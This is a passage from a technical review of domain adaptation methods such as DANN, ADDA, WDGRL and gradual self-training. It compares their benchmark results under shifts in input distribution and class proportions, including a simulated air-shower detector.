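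All the networks, including the source-only model, receive the rotation angle as an input, and their encoders contain a module that can rotate an image before it is classified. A network that learned to turn each image back by its angle would solve the task. The source-only model never trains on angles above 45°, so it must extrapolate the correction there. Few real shifts can be described so completely by one known number.

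CIDA replaces the domain classifier with a network D that estimates the angle u from the features. D minimises the squared error (D(z) − u)², and the encoder is trained to increase it. This loss reflects how far apart two angles are, whereas an ordinary domain classifier treats all domains as equally different. Wang and colleagues prove that the encoder is optimal exactly when the average angle is the same at every feature vector.

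Equal average angles do not guarantee full alignment. Suppose one cluster of features contains only images at 90°, and another contains equal numbers at 0° and 180°. Both average 90°, so CIDA does not correct the difference. PCIDA's network estimates the variance of the angle as well as its mean, which distinguishes the two clusters.

CIDA's advantage has not held up everywhere. In *Delving into the Continuous Domain Adaptation* (2022), CIDA averaged 48.5% over 13 splits of rotated EMNIST handwritten characters, and it was among the methods that did worse than the source-only model in some tests. *Reinforced Domain Selection for Continuous Domain Adaptation* (2025) lists CIDA at 85.7% on digits rotated by 0° to 180°. This is the same as the average in the table above, which covers a different range of angles, so the figure may have been copied from the earlier work.

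### Adapting in small steps

Gradual domain adaptation assumes that unlabelled data are also available from stages between the source and the target. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied self-training in this setting in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. In self-training, a classifier labels the unlabelled examples and a new classifier trains on those pseudo-labels. Gradual self-training repeats this at each stage, moving from the source towards the target.

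The experiments use artificial data with 100 features, MNIST digits and school portraits. The digits are rotated by 0–5° in the source and 55–60° in the target, and each image appears at only one angle. The portraits task is to classify gender. Its source is the oldest 2,000 photographs (1905 to 1935) and its target is 2,000 from 1969 to 1973, with 14,000 in between.

| Training | Artificial data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
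|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data together | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Direct adaptation gained at most 2 points, while adapting in small steps gained 56 points on the digits and 8.5 on the portraits. Pooling all the unlabelled data gained much less on the digits, so the order of the stages matters as well as the extra data.

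A one-dimensional example shows why small steps help self-training. Class 0 sits at −1, class 1 sits at 1, and the classifier's threshold is at 0. Each stage moves every point 0.6 to the right. After one stage, the classes are at −0.4 and 1.6, so the old threshold still labels everything correctly. Retraining on those labels puts the threshold halfway between the classes, at 0.6. After a second stage, the classes are at 0.2 and 2.2, and the new threshold is still correct. The original threshold would now label every point class 1, so self-training directly on this target would learn the wrong label for class 0.

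The method works in this example because each step is shorter than the margin, the distance from the threshold to the nearest point. Retraining must also restore the margin. After the first stage, a threshold left at 0 fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, so retraining need not move it unless training favours a wide margin. In a separate comparison on the rotated digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8% without regularisation.

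That comparison also tested soft labels, which train the new classifier on the old one's probabilities instead of its predicted classes. The old classifier already fits its own probabilities perfectly, so training on them does little to change it, and accuracy was 44.1%. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), which develops the theory further, treats the choice of hard labels as a small modification of the loss, but in this comparison hard labels raised accuracy by 40 points.

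Kumar and colleagues ran a control in which each stage replaced another twentieth of the 0–5° images with 55–60° images. Successive stages were therefore close in total variation distance, but no image was at an angle in between. Gradual self-training scored 33.5%, against 33.0% for direct self-training, which suggests that small steps help only when the images themselves change only slightly between stages.

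The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. One step multiplies the loss by at most 2/(1 − r), where r is the length of the step divided by the margin, and adds terms for the best achievable loss and the number of examples. The factor is never below 2, so taking more, smaller steps eventually makes the bound worse. To cover a distance of three margins, the best choice is five steps, which multiply the loss by at most 5 each and 3,125 in total. The bound is then useless unless the initial loss is below about 0.03%. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss does double every two steps.

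The theorem assumes that class proportions stay the same at every stage. The one-dimensional example doesn't need this assumption, because every point keeps its correct label however many points each class has. Self-training never compares the two distributions, so a change in proportions does not by itself push examples across the boundary the way it does in alignment. The change can still raise the error when the classifier is already weak on the class that grows.

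The direct-adaptation baseline is also self-training, so the comparison with it does not test DANN. CUA gives some indication of how stepwise adaptation performs in a setting closer to DANN's. It beat DANN by 5 points on average, but its steps were 45° long, it scored below the source-only model in the first target band, and errors in one step carry over to the next.

Adapting in steps does not always help on less tidy data. *Two stages domain invariant representation learners solve the large co-variate shift* (2024) adapts between phone sensor datasets that differ in both user and phone model. It tests CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of features, both directly and in steps. Among eleven of these transfers, the stepwise version beat the direct one in only four. In transfers to an older Samsung phone, the stepwise version scored 39.5% against the direct version's 24.5% when the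 source was a Nexus 4, but 28.9% against 37.3% when the source was a Galaxy S3.

### Patients' age, calendar time and new malware

Wang and colleagues also tested their methods on breathing signals, from which a network predicts whether a sleeper is awake or in light, deep or REM sleep. The domain is the sleeper's age. In one task, the network was trained on people aged 44 to 52 and adapted to people up to 90. The source-only model scored 77.4%, DANN 77.1%, ADDA 78.0% and PCIDA 80.6%. In all three tasks of this kind, DANN scored 0.2 to 0.5 points below the source-only model, and ADDA scored slightly above it.

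Older people generally spend less time in deep sleep, so the class proportions probably change with age along with the signals. Features that are independent of age would then force errors by the counting argument, for CIDA as much as for DANN. Wang and colleagues prove that alignment can preserve all the information useful for predicting the label when the label is independent of the domain. When the label depends on the domain, they argue only that a continuous age retains more information than age groups, which doesn't remove the conflict between alignment and accuracy.

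*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect of drift over calendar time by training models on earlier data and testing them on later data in six tasks. It compares ordinary training with twelve other methods, none of which is DANN, ADDA or WDGRL. One of the twelve, CORAL-T, aligns features across overlapping windows of the training years. It is given no data from the test years, not even unlabeled data, so its results are a weaker test of alignment than adaptation to a known target would be.

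| Task | Ordinary training, same period | Ordinary training, later period | CORAL-T, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook photographs | 98.0% | 79.5% | 77.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| News category from headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| Research field from paper titles | 53.8% | 45.9% | 42.3% |

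CORAL-T did worse than ordinary training on five of the six tasks. It did better by 5 points on the sixth, death in hospital, but that gain is uncertain because the ordinary model's scores had a standard deviation of 9 points across runs.

Yao and colleagues report the number of examples in each period but not the share of each class, so their counts don't show whether changing class proportions caused the drops. For two of the tasks, a change in proportions cannot be the whole explanation. AUC does not depend on how many patients die, so the 18-point fall on the mortality task means that the records of patients who died, or of those who survived, changed. In the yearbooks, the error rate rose from 2% to 20.5%. If only the proportions had changed, one gender would have had an error rate of at least 20.5% in the training years too, and would have had to make up less than a tenth of those photographs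 for the overall error to be 2%. The same reasoning applies to the portraits that Kumar and colleagues used, which come from the same collection.

The other four tasks are ambiguous. The news task keeps only categories that appear in every year, so none disappears, but a category can still grow or shrink. In the research paper task, Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" moved from the security literature towards machine learning. Reweighting classes would not correct this change in the labelling rule p(y|x).

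Later years are not always harder. Models trained on yearbook photographs up to around 1970 did better on photographs from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, so the number of years between domains is only a rough measure of how different they are.

Malware changes much faster. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) used monthly collections of Windows programs from March to December 2024. Each month had 81 to 126 malware families, and 27% to 50% of them had not appeared the month before. When the task is to separate malicious from harmless programs, a new family changes the inputs within the malicious class. The classes are also very uneven, since most Windows programs are harmless. This is label shift only if the proportions change from month to month, and the family counts do not show whether they did.

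Li and Bertino found that adversarial alignment was weak when no target labels were available. They explain that the adversarial loss only requires that the domain can't be predicted from the features, so the encoder may discard information that matters for the target class. Their method adds a reconstruction loss, much as Johansson and colleagues suggested. The representation has one part common to both domains and another specific to each, and the two together must reproduce the input. The method then filters out doubtful pseudo-labels and trains a new classifier on the rest.

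The full method improved accuracy by up to 12.6% over no adaptation and stayed within 4% of a model trained with target labels. Because the method combines several corrections, the gain cannot be credited to alignment. The method was most effective when each class had at least 244 target examples, so rare classes remained a problem even with the filter.

### Comparing DANN, ADDA and WDGRL

No study seems to have run all three methods side by side at increasing distances. The closest comparisons cover one or two of them.

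pytorch-ada's *Digits datasets*, a results page for a software library, compares DANN and WDGRL using the same network and default settings. On the transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M, which places the same digits over photographs, the averages of five runs were 34.0% for the source-only model, 37.5% for DANN, 52.0% for WDGRL and 68.4% for CDAN. The class proportions match, so this result favours the Wasserstein critic for reasons unrelated to label shift. It is a single distance, though, and earlier work reported more than 80% for adversarial adaptation on the same transfer. The difference between implementations is larger than the difference between DANN and WDGRL.

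*An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) tests ADDA on all six transfers between MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Target accuracy rose by an average of 16.6 points in the four transfers that involve MNIST, including 25.8 points from MNIST to USPS. It barely changed in the two between USPS and SVHN, rising 0.9 points in one and falling 0.25 in the other. The adapted model also lost accuracy on its source data in every case, by as much as 50 points when the source was SVHN. The paper attributes this to drastic domain shifts. But ones are much more common than nines in SVHN, so distance and class proportions change together in these pairs.

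*Selection bias in bioinformatics* (Tociu, 2026), a master's thesis, compares DANN, WDGRL, MDD (which aligns domains by comparing the margins of two classifiers) and eight other techniques under a controlled bias. It uses five two-class datasets with classes of equal size. Within each class, the procedure finds clusters of similar examples and draws most of the training set from one of them, up to a chosen percentage. The classes stay equal in size, so raising the percentage makes the training data less representative without creating label shift. The deep methods were less stable than simpler ones. However, they adapted to a broad unlabelled pool rather than to the test set, so a poor score here does not show how a method would perform when adapting directly to its target.

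### Changing distance and proportions independently

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) varies the class proportions and the amount of noise in the training images separately to measure how much each contributes. The models were trained without adaptation and tested on unaltered images. Changing the proportions alone lowered performance by less than 0.3 points on average. Moderate noise lowered it by about 2 points, and the strongest noise lowered it by around 20 points, with large differences between runs.

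For a source-only model, then, distance can matter far more than class proportions. But DANN's performance fell sharply when only the proportions changed, and *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) found that the drop grew with the size of the change. Testing DANN, ADDA and WDGRL on the same grid of noise levels and class proportions would separate the effects of distance and proportions. Also running each method with the true importance weights would show what share of the drop comes from proportions at each distance.

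*Generalizability of Deep Domain Adaptation in case of Sample Selection Bias* (Witting, 2023), a bachelor's thesis, comes close to such a design for DANN, with two kinds of shift at two strengths. The first moves all the points of a domain by a random amount, which leaves the class proportions unchanged. The second selects source and target examples near two different points in feature space. Selecting by features alone produces covariate shift, but it also changes the class proportions if the classes occupy different regions. Witting notes that DANN is sensitive to class balance, so only the first kind of shift isolates the effect of distance.

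Two strengths of shift may also be too few to test. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) measured CDANN, a class-conditional version of DANN, at eleven degrees of shift. Accuracy stayed above 99% for the first three, then fell to 94%, 67%, 34% and 17% at the next four. At the fifth degree, the standard deviation between runs was 19 points. An experiment that tested only the third and eighth degrees would show one success and one complete failure, but not the range between them where a better method could make a difference.

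## Benchmark comparisons, from the first papers to RLSbench

The papers that introduced DANN, ADDA and WDGRL reported gains on nearly every dataset they used. Most of their tests paired domains with similar class proportions, so they were unlikely to reveal failures caused by differing proportions. Later benchmarks vary the proportions or use data from real applications, and DANN does no better than a source-only model on many of their datasets.

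### Results in the original papers

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a network trained on labelled target data, where the paper reports it.

| Method | Transfer | Source-only | Adapted | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| DANN | Synthetic digits to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| DANN | SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
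| DANN | Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| DANN | Office-31, Amazon to webcam | 64.2% | 73.0% | – |
| DANN | Amazon reviews, average of 12 tasks | 76.1% | 76.3% | – |
| ADDA | MNIST to USPS | 75.2% | 89.4% | – |
| ADDA | USPS to MNIST | 57.1% | 90.1% | – |
| ADDA | SVHN to MNIST | 60.1% | 76.0% | – |
| ADDA | Colour photographs to depth images | 13.9% | 21.1% | 46.8% |
| WDGRL | Amazon reviews, average of 12 tasks | 77.8% | 82.4% | – |
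| WDGRL | Office-Caltech, average of 12 tasks | 85.4% | 92.7% | – |

In the first four rows, DANN closed between 43% and 80% of the gap between the source-only model and the model trained on target labels. On Office-31, its gain depended on how much room for improvement the source-only model left. DANN gained 9 points when adapting from Amazon pictures to webcam shots, but only 0.3 and 1.4 points between webcam and SLR photographs, where the source-only model already scored 96% to 98%.

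DANN failed on the transfer from MNIST to SVHN, where the source-only model reached about 25% accuracy and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* reports no improvement from adaptation. According to the paper, a network trained on plain MNIST digits gives SVHN house numbers very different features, whereas the features of the two datasets already overlap in a network trained on the more varied SVHN images. The difference in class proportions cannot explain why only this direction failed, because it is the same whichever dataset is the source. In the later tests by Shu and colleagues, DANN beat its baseline on this transfer, but they had labelled target images for choosing the settings.

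ADDA reached 76.0% accuracy from SVHN to MNIST, compared with 73.9% for DANN, but Tzeng and colleagues copied the DANN figure from the original paper, which had a weaker source-only model. DANN gained 19 points over its own baseline, and ADDA gained 16.

The depth images are the only test in the table with very uneven class sizes. Of the 2,401 target images, 611 show chairs and 17 show toilets. Tzeng and colleagues describe ADDA's 21.1% as an average over classes, but their figures for the model trained on target labels add up only if the reported accuracy is the share of all images classified correctly. By that measure, labelling every image "chair" would have scored 25%. ADDA still helped, because the source-only model had labelled most of the images "pillow". After adaptation the model predicted a much wider range of objects, and its accuracy on counters rose from 2.9% to 44.7%. Both domains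 come from one collection of indoor scenes, so their class proportions are probably similar, in which case alignment would have forced few errors.

WDGRL beat DANN by 1.7 points on Amazon reviews and by 5.1 on Office-Caltech, a set of ten object classes in four small domains. Simpler methods came closer. CORAL was within 0.3 points of WDGRL on the reviews, and maximum mean discrepancy, which matches average features after a fixed transformation, was within 0.7 on Office-Caltech. Shen and colleagues attribute WDGRL's advantage over DANN to more reliable gradients, an explanation unrelated to class proportions.

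### Why these tests hid the problem

MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits on new backgrounds, so its class proportions match MNIST's by construction. The Amazon reviews that Shen and colleagues used have balanced classes. Between MNIST and USPS, the accuracy ceiling for a perfectly aligned model is at least 88%. ADDA's source-only models scored 75% and 57% in the two directions, so alignment could improve accuracy greatly before reaching the ceiling. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that most domain adaptation benchmarks have little or no shift in class proportions.

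Choosing hyperparameters by target accuracy can also hide negative transfer. A DANN with a very small λ is almost a source-only model. If researchers try several values of λ, including very small ones, and keep the one with the highest target accuracy, the result can hardly fall below the source-only score, even if larger values do much worse. Choosing this way also inflates gains, and a hospital without target labels could not do it.

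Results on the Amazon reviews give a rough idea of how much the method of choosing settings matters. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* used reverse validation, which needs no target labels, and DANN gained 0.2 points on average but did worse than the plain network on two of the twelve tasks. Shen and colleagues searched a grid of settings and reported each method's best result, presumably the best on the target. DANN gained 2.9 points in their experiments. Their network was larger and they used a different optimiser, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

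### Choosing settings without target labels

Several scores can stand in for target accuracy when there are no target labels. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) measured how well these scores correlate with target accuracy, using 20 methods that do not train a deep network and 12 datasets, four of them simulated. A correlation of 1 would mean the score ranks models perfectly.

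| Score | What it measures | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circular validation | Adapts to the target and back again, then checks the recovered source labels, as reverse validation does | 0.71 |
| Importance-weighted accuracy | Accuracy on source examples, with more weight on those that resemble the target | 0.56 |
| MixVal | Whether predictions stay consistent on mixtures of target examples | 0.34 |
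| Three others, including the entropy of the target predictions | Mostly how confident or well clustered the predictions are | 0.06 or less |

A value close to 1 on either of the two best scores occurred with target accuracies anywhere from 50% to 100%. A model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy because it can be high even when the model has matched target images with the wrong classes.

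Lalou and colleagues left circular validation out of their tests of deep networks because it requires training each network twice. They chose each method's validation score, which was MixVal for DANN, by its average target accuracy over the real datasets, so a little information from the target labels still entered the comparison.

DANN's gains under these conditions were modest. It raised accuracy from 85% to 90% between MNIST and USPS, from 77% to 79% on Office-31 and from 58% to 59% on Office-Home. The paper's text says DANN improved on every dataset, but its table shows a fall from 54% to 41% on a small set of brain recordings. Lalou and colleagues describe DANN as hard to validate and its settings as hard to choose across different kinds of data.

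### A benchmark that varies the class proportions

Garg and colleagues built RLSbench to test adaptation under relaxed label shift. Eleven of its 14 datasets contain images, one contains online comments, and two contain tabular records, one on incomes and the other on hospital readmissions. Each dataset has one source and three to six targets, for 56 source-target pairs in total. In nearly every dataset, one target is a held-out part of the source, so changing its class proportions produces pure label shift.

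The source stays as it is and only the target's proportions change, because in practice people can often choose their training data but not the population they will meet. Garg and colleagues draw the new proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to 1. For each class,

β_y = α × (original share of class y in the target)

and the β values are the parameters of the distribution. The new shares equal the original ones on average, and a smaller α spreads them more widely. Suppose two classes start out equally common. By this formula, at α = 10 the share of the first class falls between about 35% and 65% two times out of three. At α = 0.5, one of the two classes makes up more than 90% of the target in about six draws out of ten.

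The benchmark uses α = 10, 3, 1 and 0.5 as well as the original proportions. With two random seeds for each of these five settings, the 56 pairs become 560. Garg and colleagues ran 13 adaptation methods on them and trained more than 30,000 models. For each dataset, they chose the learning rate and regularisation by the source-only model's accuracy on held-out source data, and used the same values for all methods. For the remaining settings they followed the original papers. They used target labels only to calculate the final scores.

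When α was 3 or more, the change in class proportions made little difference, and the adaptation methods often beat the source-only model. Accuracy fell at α = 1 and α = 0.5. On images, every method except Noisy Student, which repeatedly retrains a network from scratch on its own pseudo-labels, often did worse than the source-only model. DANN did too on the online comments, while CDANN (the benchmark's name for CDAN) was less sensitive to the change.

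The failure therefore extends beyond adversarial training to FixMatch, which trains on its own confident predictions, and BN-adapt, which only recalculates the means and variances that a network uses to normalise its features. Those statistics depend on the mix of classes in the target data, so recalculating them amounts to a crude form of alignment.

Garg and colleagues plot the results for each α but give numbers only as averages over all five settings. By these averages, DANN scored below the source-only model on 8 of the 14 datasets, by 9 points on satellite images and by 2.3 points or less on the other seven. It scored higher on the remaining six datasets, including by 16 points on VisDA, 10 on microscope slides of possible tumours and 7 on Office-Home.

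The size of these gains depends on the baseline. Garg and colleagues trained both DANN and the source-only model on randomly cropped and distorted images, which raised the source-only model's average over the image datasets from 66.0% to 68.9%. DANN averaged 70.9%, which is 2 points above this stronger baseline but about 5 points above the source-only model trained without these augmentations.

IW-DANN and IW-CDANN, the benchmark's names for IWDAN and IWCDAN, did little better than the methods they were meant to improve. On images, IW-DANN averaged 70.8% against DANN's 70.9%, and IW-CDANN averaged 71.5% against CDANN's 71.4%. Garg and colleagues write that the weights bring some improvement, but under severe shifts both methods often did worse than the source-only model.

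Tachet des Combes and colleagues obtained a much better result with the same idea, and several differences between the studies may contribute to the gap. They reported each method's best epoch on the target, while RLSbench stops training based on source accuracy. The shifts at α = 0.5 are probably larger than most of those in the earlier study, and Tong and colleagues also saw the weighted method break down under severe imbalance. Garg and colleagues add that weights in a loss have little effect on a large network trained for many epochs. Such a network can fit every training example, so it has little need to trade one class against another. Garg and colleagues also describe IW-DANN as applying the estimated weights to the label loss, where the original method uses weights that only balance the source classes.

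### Balancing the data and reweighting the classifier

Garg and colleagues propose a correction that works with almost any adaptation method. It has five steps:

1. Resample the source data so that every class is equally common.
2. At the start of each epoch, classify the target examples with the current model, and resample them so that every predicted class is equally common.
3. Run one epoch of the adaptation method on the two balanced samples, then return to step 2 until training ends.
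4. Estimate the target's class proportions from the finished classifier's predictions on held-out data.
5. Multiply each predicted probability by the estimated share of its class, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

If f_j is the predicted probability of class j and q_j is its estimated share, the last step is

f′_j = q_j f_j / Σ_c q_c f_c

Steps 1 and 2 are meant to remove the difference in class proportions, which would otherwise cause alignment to produce errors. The model then has no information about which classes are common in the target, so step 5 adds it.

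The label shift hospital from the invented X-ray example shows the effect of the last two steps. There, 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a shadow on the film, and 80% of the patients are ill. In a balanced sample, 40 of every 100 ill patients and 90 of every 100 healthy ones have clear films, so the probability of illness given a clear film is 40/130, or 31%. The classifier calls these patients healthy, and its accuracy on the target is 66%. The estimator finds the true share of 80%, and reweighting gives

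0.31 × 0.8 / (0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2) = 64%

The corrected classifier calls patients with clear films ill as well, and its accuracy rises to 80%, the best possible there.

Steps 2 and 4 are only approximate in practice. Step 2 balances the target by predicted labels, as Jiang and colleagues do, so it only narrows the difference in label proportions. Step 4 mainly uses RLLS, a version of the estimator by Lipton and colleagues that pulls the importance weights towards 1. RLLS assumes pure label shift, which most of the benchmark's pairs don't satisfy.

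Garg and colleagues report that the correction often adds 2 to 10 points of accuracy when label proportions shift a lot, and changes accuracy by less than half a point when they do not shift. The average gains over all five settings are smaller, and the table shows them for the source-only model with step 5 alone and for DANN with the full correction.

| Dataset | Source-only | Source-only, reweighted | DANN | DANN, corrected |
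|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven image datasets | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| VisDA | 53.4% | 52.1% | 69.7% | 73.2% |
| Tumour slides | 77.0% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 88.8% |
| Satellite images | 69.0% | 70.3% | 60.1% | 54.5% |
| Online comments | 86.8% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Income | 77.4% | 80.0% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
| Hospital readmission | 57.6% | 59.0% | 56.4% | 59.2% |

On the comments and the two tabular datasets, the corrected DANN gained 2 to 3 points, but reweighting the source-only model gave about the same accuracy. The gain there came from knowing the target's label proportions, and alignment added almost nothing. On VisDA and the tumour slides, reweighting the source-only model changed little, but the corrected DANN was 11 to 20 points better than the source-only model.

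The correction made DANN less accurate on the satellite images. Reweighting alone raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 61.6%, while balancing alone lowered it to 56.4%, so balancing caused the drop. Wrong predicted labels are a plausible reason, since balancing uses the model's predictions and they are right only 60% of the time.

No method was best on every type of data. FixMatch with the correction was best on images, at 74.1%, the reweighted source-only model on the comments, and CDANN with the correction on the tabular data. BN-adapt with the correction takes little computation because it barely changes the network, and at α = 0.5 it often beat all the other methods on images.

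### When to stop training

DANN's target accuracy can fall during training, so the result depends on when training stops. Garg and colleagues stopped at the epoch with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. They repeated the comparison with the epoch chosen by target accuracy, which requires target labels. Choosing by target accuracy added about 2 points on images and about 8 on tabular data, for every method. On the online comments it added about 2 points without the correction and almost nothing with it. The gain generally grew with the size of the shift in class proportions.

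Eight points is several times the largest difference between methods on the tabular datasets, so two papers can reach different conclusions about a method just because they use different stopping rules.

RLSbench includes DANN and CDANN but not ADDA or WDGRL, so it supports conclusions only about the first two. Lalou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on Wasserstein matching from simulated data. They tested optimal transport, which moves the source examples onto the target along the plan that defines a Wasserstein distance and trains a classifier on the moved examples. Optimal transport raised accuracy from 66% to 82% when the inputs within each class changed, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when only the class proportions changed. WDGRL may behave differently because it matches learned features through a critic, but these results fit the pattern the proofs predict.

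### Shifts in real applications

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested adaptation on shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals, countries and camera locations. Their benchmark, WILDS 2.0, adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets. They ran DANN on six of these datasets, and it did not beat the source-only model on any.

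| Task | Measure | Source-only | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Average F1 score over classes | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Accuracy | 82.0% | 68.4% |
| Wealth from satellite images | Correlation, worse of urban and rural areas | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Biological activity of molecules | Average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 |
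| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2% | 53.3% |

Three of the six differences are smaller than a point. A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the other three, because the same code outperformed the source-only model on a standard transfer from photographs to sketches.

Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method on labelled data from other domains, such as another hospital. This is more information than users of unsupervised adaptation normally have, and it should have led to a small λ wherever alignment was harmful. DANN still lost 14 points on the tissue slides, which suggests that performance at one new hospital was a poor predictor of performance at another.

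The benchmark does not control class proportions, so it cannot show how much they contributed. For example, cameras differ in how often each animal species appears, but also in lighting and background. The wealth task predicts a number and has no classes, but countries differ in their distribution of wealth. Features that match across countries would lead to the same distribution of predictions in each, by the same reasoning as the counting argument.

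Garg and colleagues used slides from the same collection and adapted part of their DANN code from WILDS, but they found that DANN gained 10 points, while Sagawa and colleagues found that it lost 14. The RLSbench averages include a target from the source hospitals and five sets of class proportions, and the two studies chose their settings differently. Results on these slides also vary widely between runs, with standard deviations in WILDS of 7 points for the source-only model and 9 for DANN. A single benchmark result on this dataset is therefore weak evidence for or against alignment.

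Most of the gains in WILDS came from methods other than alignment. On the tissue slides, distorting the training images raised the source-only model's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, and Noisy Student reached 86.7%. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% by pretraining the network with SwAV, which learns from unlabelled images by grouping altered versions of the same picture, and then training on source labels. Pretraining uses the unlabelled target data without requiring the source and target feature distributions to match, so a difference in class proportions does not force errors. Neither SwAV nor Noisy Student beat the source-only model on the wealth task or the camera-trap photographs.

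### Large pretrained encoders

These benchmarks leave open whether adversarial alignment still helps when the encoder is a large pretrained model. The pretrained encoders they combine with DANN are mainly ImageNet-trained networks such as ResNet-50 and relatives of the language model BERT. None of the benchmarks tests DANN on a model like CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and texts from the internet.

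The results with these smaller encoders are mixed. Lalou and colleagues report gains of 2 points on Office-31 and 1 point on Office-Home with a pretrained ResNet-50. With BERT variants, DANN brought no gain on the Amazon reviews in WILDS or the online comments in RLSbench.

Pretraining alone does not remove the shift. Lalou and colleagues also converted newsgroup posts into vectors with a pretrained language model, reduced them to 50 dimensions and trained an ordinary classifier on them. It scored 59% on the target, compared with 100% for a classifier trained on target labels. A linear map that aligns the two domains raised the score to 82%. On Amazon reviews, where Lalou and colleagues note a shift in class proportions, the same map left accuracy at 70%, and several more flexible maps lowered it. These methods are not adversarial, but the results suggest that alignment can still correct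 some of the shift after pretraining.

The counting argument holds for encoders of any size. If a pretrained encoder makes the source-only model more accurate, that model is more likely to be above the ceiling already. Perfect alignment would then lower its accuracy unless the method also corrects for the class proportions.

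## Studies on physics, behavioural and text data

Physicists often train a network to predict a quantity whose distribution they want to measure. For example, a cosmic ray that hits the atmosphere sets off an air shower, a cascade of secondary particles that ground detectors partly record. Networks trained on simulated showers estimate the energy of each real cosmic ray, and these estimates together give the energy spectrum, the distribution of cosmic-ray energies. The spectrum corresponds to the class proportions in classification. Features that have the same distribution in simulated and real showers push the estimated spectrum towards the simulated one, which biases the measurement.

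### A simulated air-shower detector

Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, tested this on an invented detector, for which the true energies are known. Nine stations in a square grid each record a pulse, which is weaker farther from the centre of the shower. An encoder turns the nine pulses into 32 features. A small network estimates the energy from these features, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, and a domain classifier receives the same features through a gradient reversal layer, as in DANN.

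The energy estimator in the experiment trains on 40,000 labelled simulated showers with evenly spread energies. The target is 30,000 unlabelled showers that stand in for real data and have an average energy of 0.286. The domain classifier compares the target showers with another 30,000 simulated showers, whose energy spectrum is the physicist's guess at the real one. The estimator can therefore train on the whole range of energies even when the guess is narrow.

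Kharuk measures the error as the Wasserstein-1 distance between the estimated and true target spectra, averaged over five runs. The error is 0.003 when the simulation is perfect. The table shows the results when the simulation is wrong about the pulse shape, how fast the signal weakens with distance, or the spectrum.

| What the simulation gets wrong | Spectrum error, no adaptation | Spectrum error, DANN |
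|---|---|---|
| Pulse shape | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Weakening with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Spectrum | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Weakening with distance and spectrum | 0.143 | 0.14 |

DANN removed most of the error in the first two rows, where the guessed spectrum was correct. In the second row, real signals weaken faster with distance than simulated ones, so the unadapted network underestimates the energies. Because the nine stations lie at different distances, their signals can be used to infer both the energy and the rate of weakening, and adaptation trained the encoder to use that information.

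When only the energy spectrum was wrong, the unadapted network was already as accurate as the detector allows, and DANN tripled its error. With an adaptation strength λ of 0.15 or more, training collapsed and the estimates were unrelated to the true energies.

A version of the counting argument applies to energies. If the features match perfectly, the estimated energies have the same distribution in both domains. By the triangle inequality, the errors of the two estimated spectra then add up to at least the distance between the two true spectra. The guessed spectrum had an average energy of 0.4, so that distance is at least 0.114. DANN's error of 0.009 is much smaller, so alignment was probably far from complete. Simulated and real showers of the same energy look identical here, so the encoder cannot shift its estimates for one without shifting them for the other, and the loss on labelled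 showers penalises such shifts.

That protection disappears when the real showers also look different. The encoder can then change their energy estimates without changing those of the labelled showers, just as an image encoder can change the features of photographs without changing those of renderings. No value of λ gave DANN a spectrum error below 0.14. The unadapted network had squeezed the estimates towards low energies, and DANN spread them too far apart. Copying the guessed spectrum exactly would give an error of only 0.114, so the pull towards the guess cannot be the only cause of DANN's error.

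### A domain classifier at chance

In the successful run with the wrong rate of weakening, the domain classifier's loss ended at ln 2, the value for random guessing, which would normally count as a sign of alignment. Kharuk then froze the features and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to identify the domain on half of the showers. It was correct for 94% of the other half, compared with 83% without adaptation, so DANN made the domains easier to distinguish while it cut the spectrum error tenfold.

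The domain classifier in the network was more flexible than a logistic regression, so its size does not explain the failure. It probably could not keep up with an encoder that changed at every step. Its loss also ended at ln 2 in runs where adaptation failed, so the loss does not show whether adaptation succeeded. Kharuk attributes the 94% to the task, because the encoder must keep information about the rate of weakening to estimate the energy, and that information reveals the domain.

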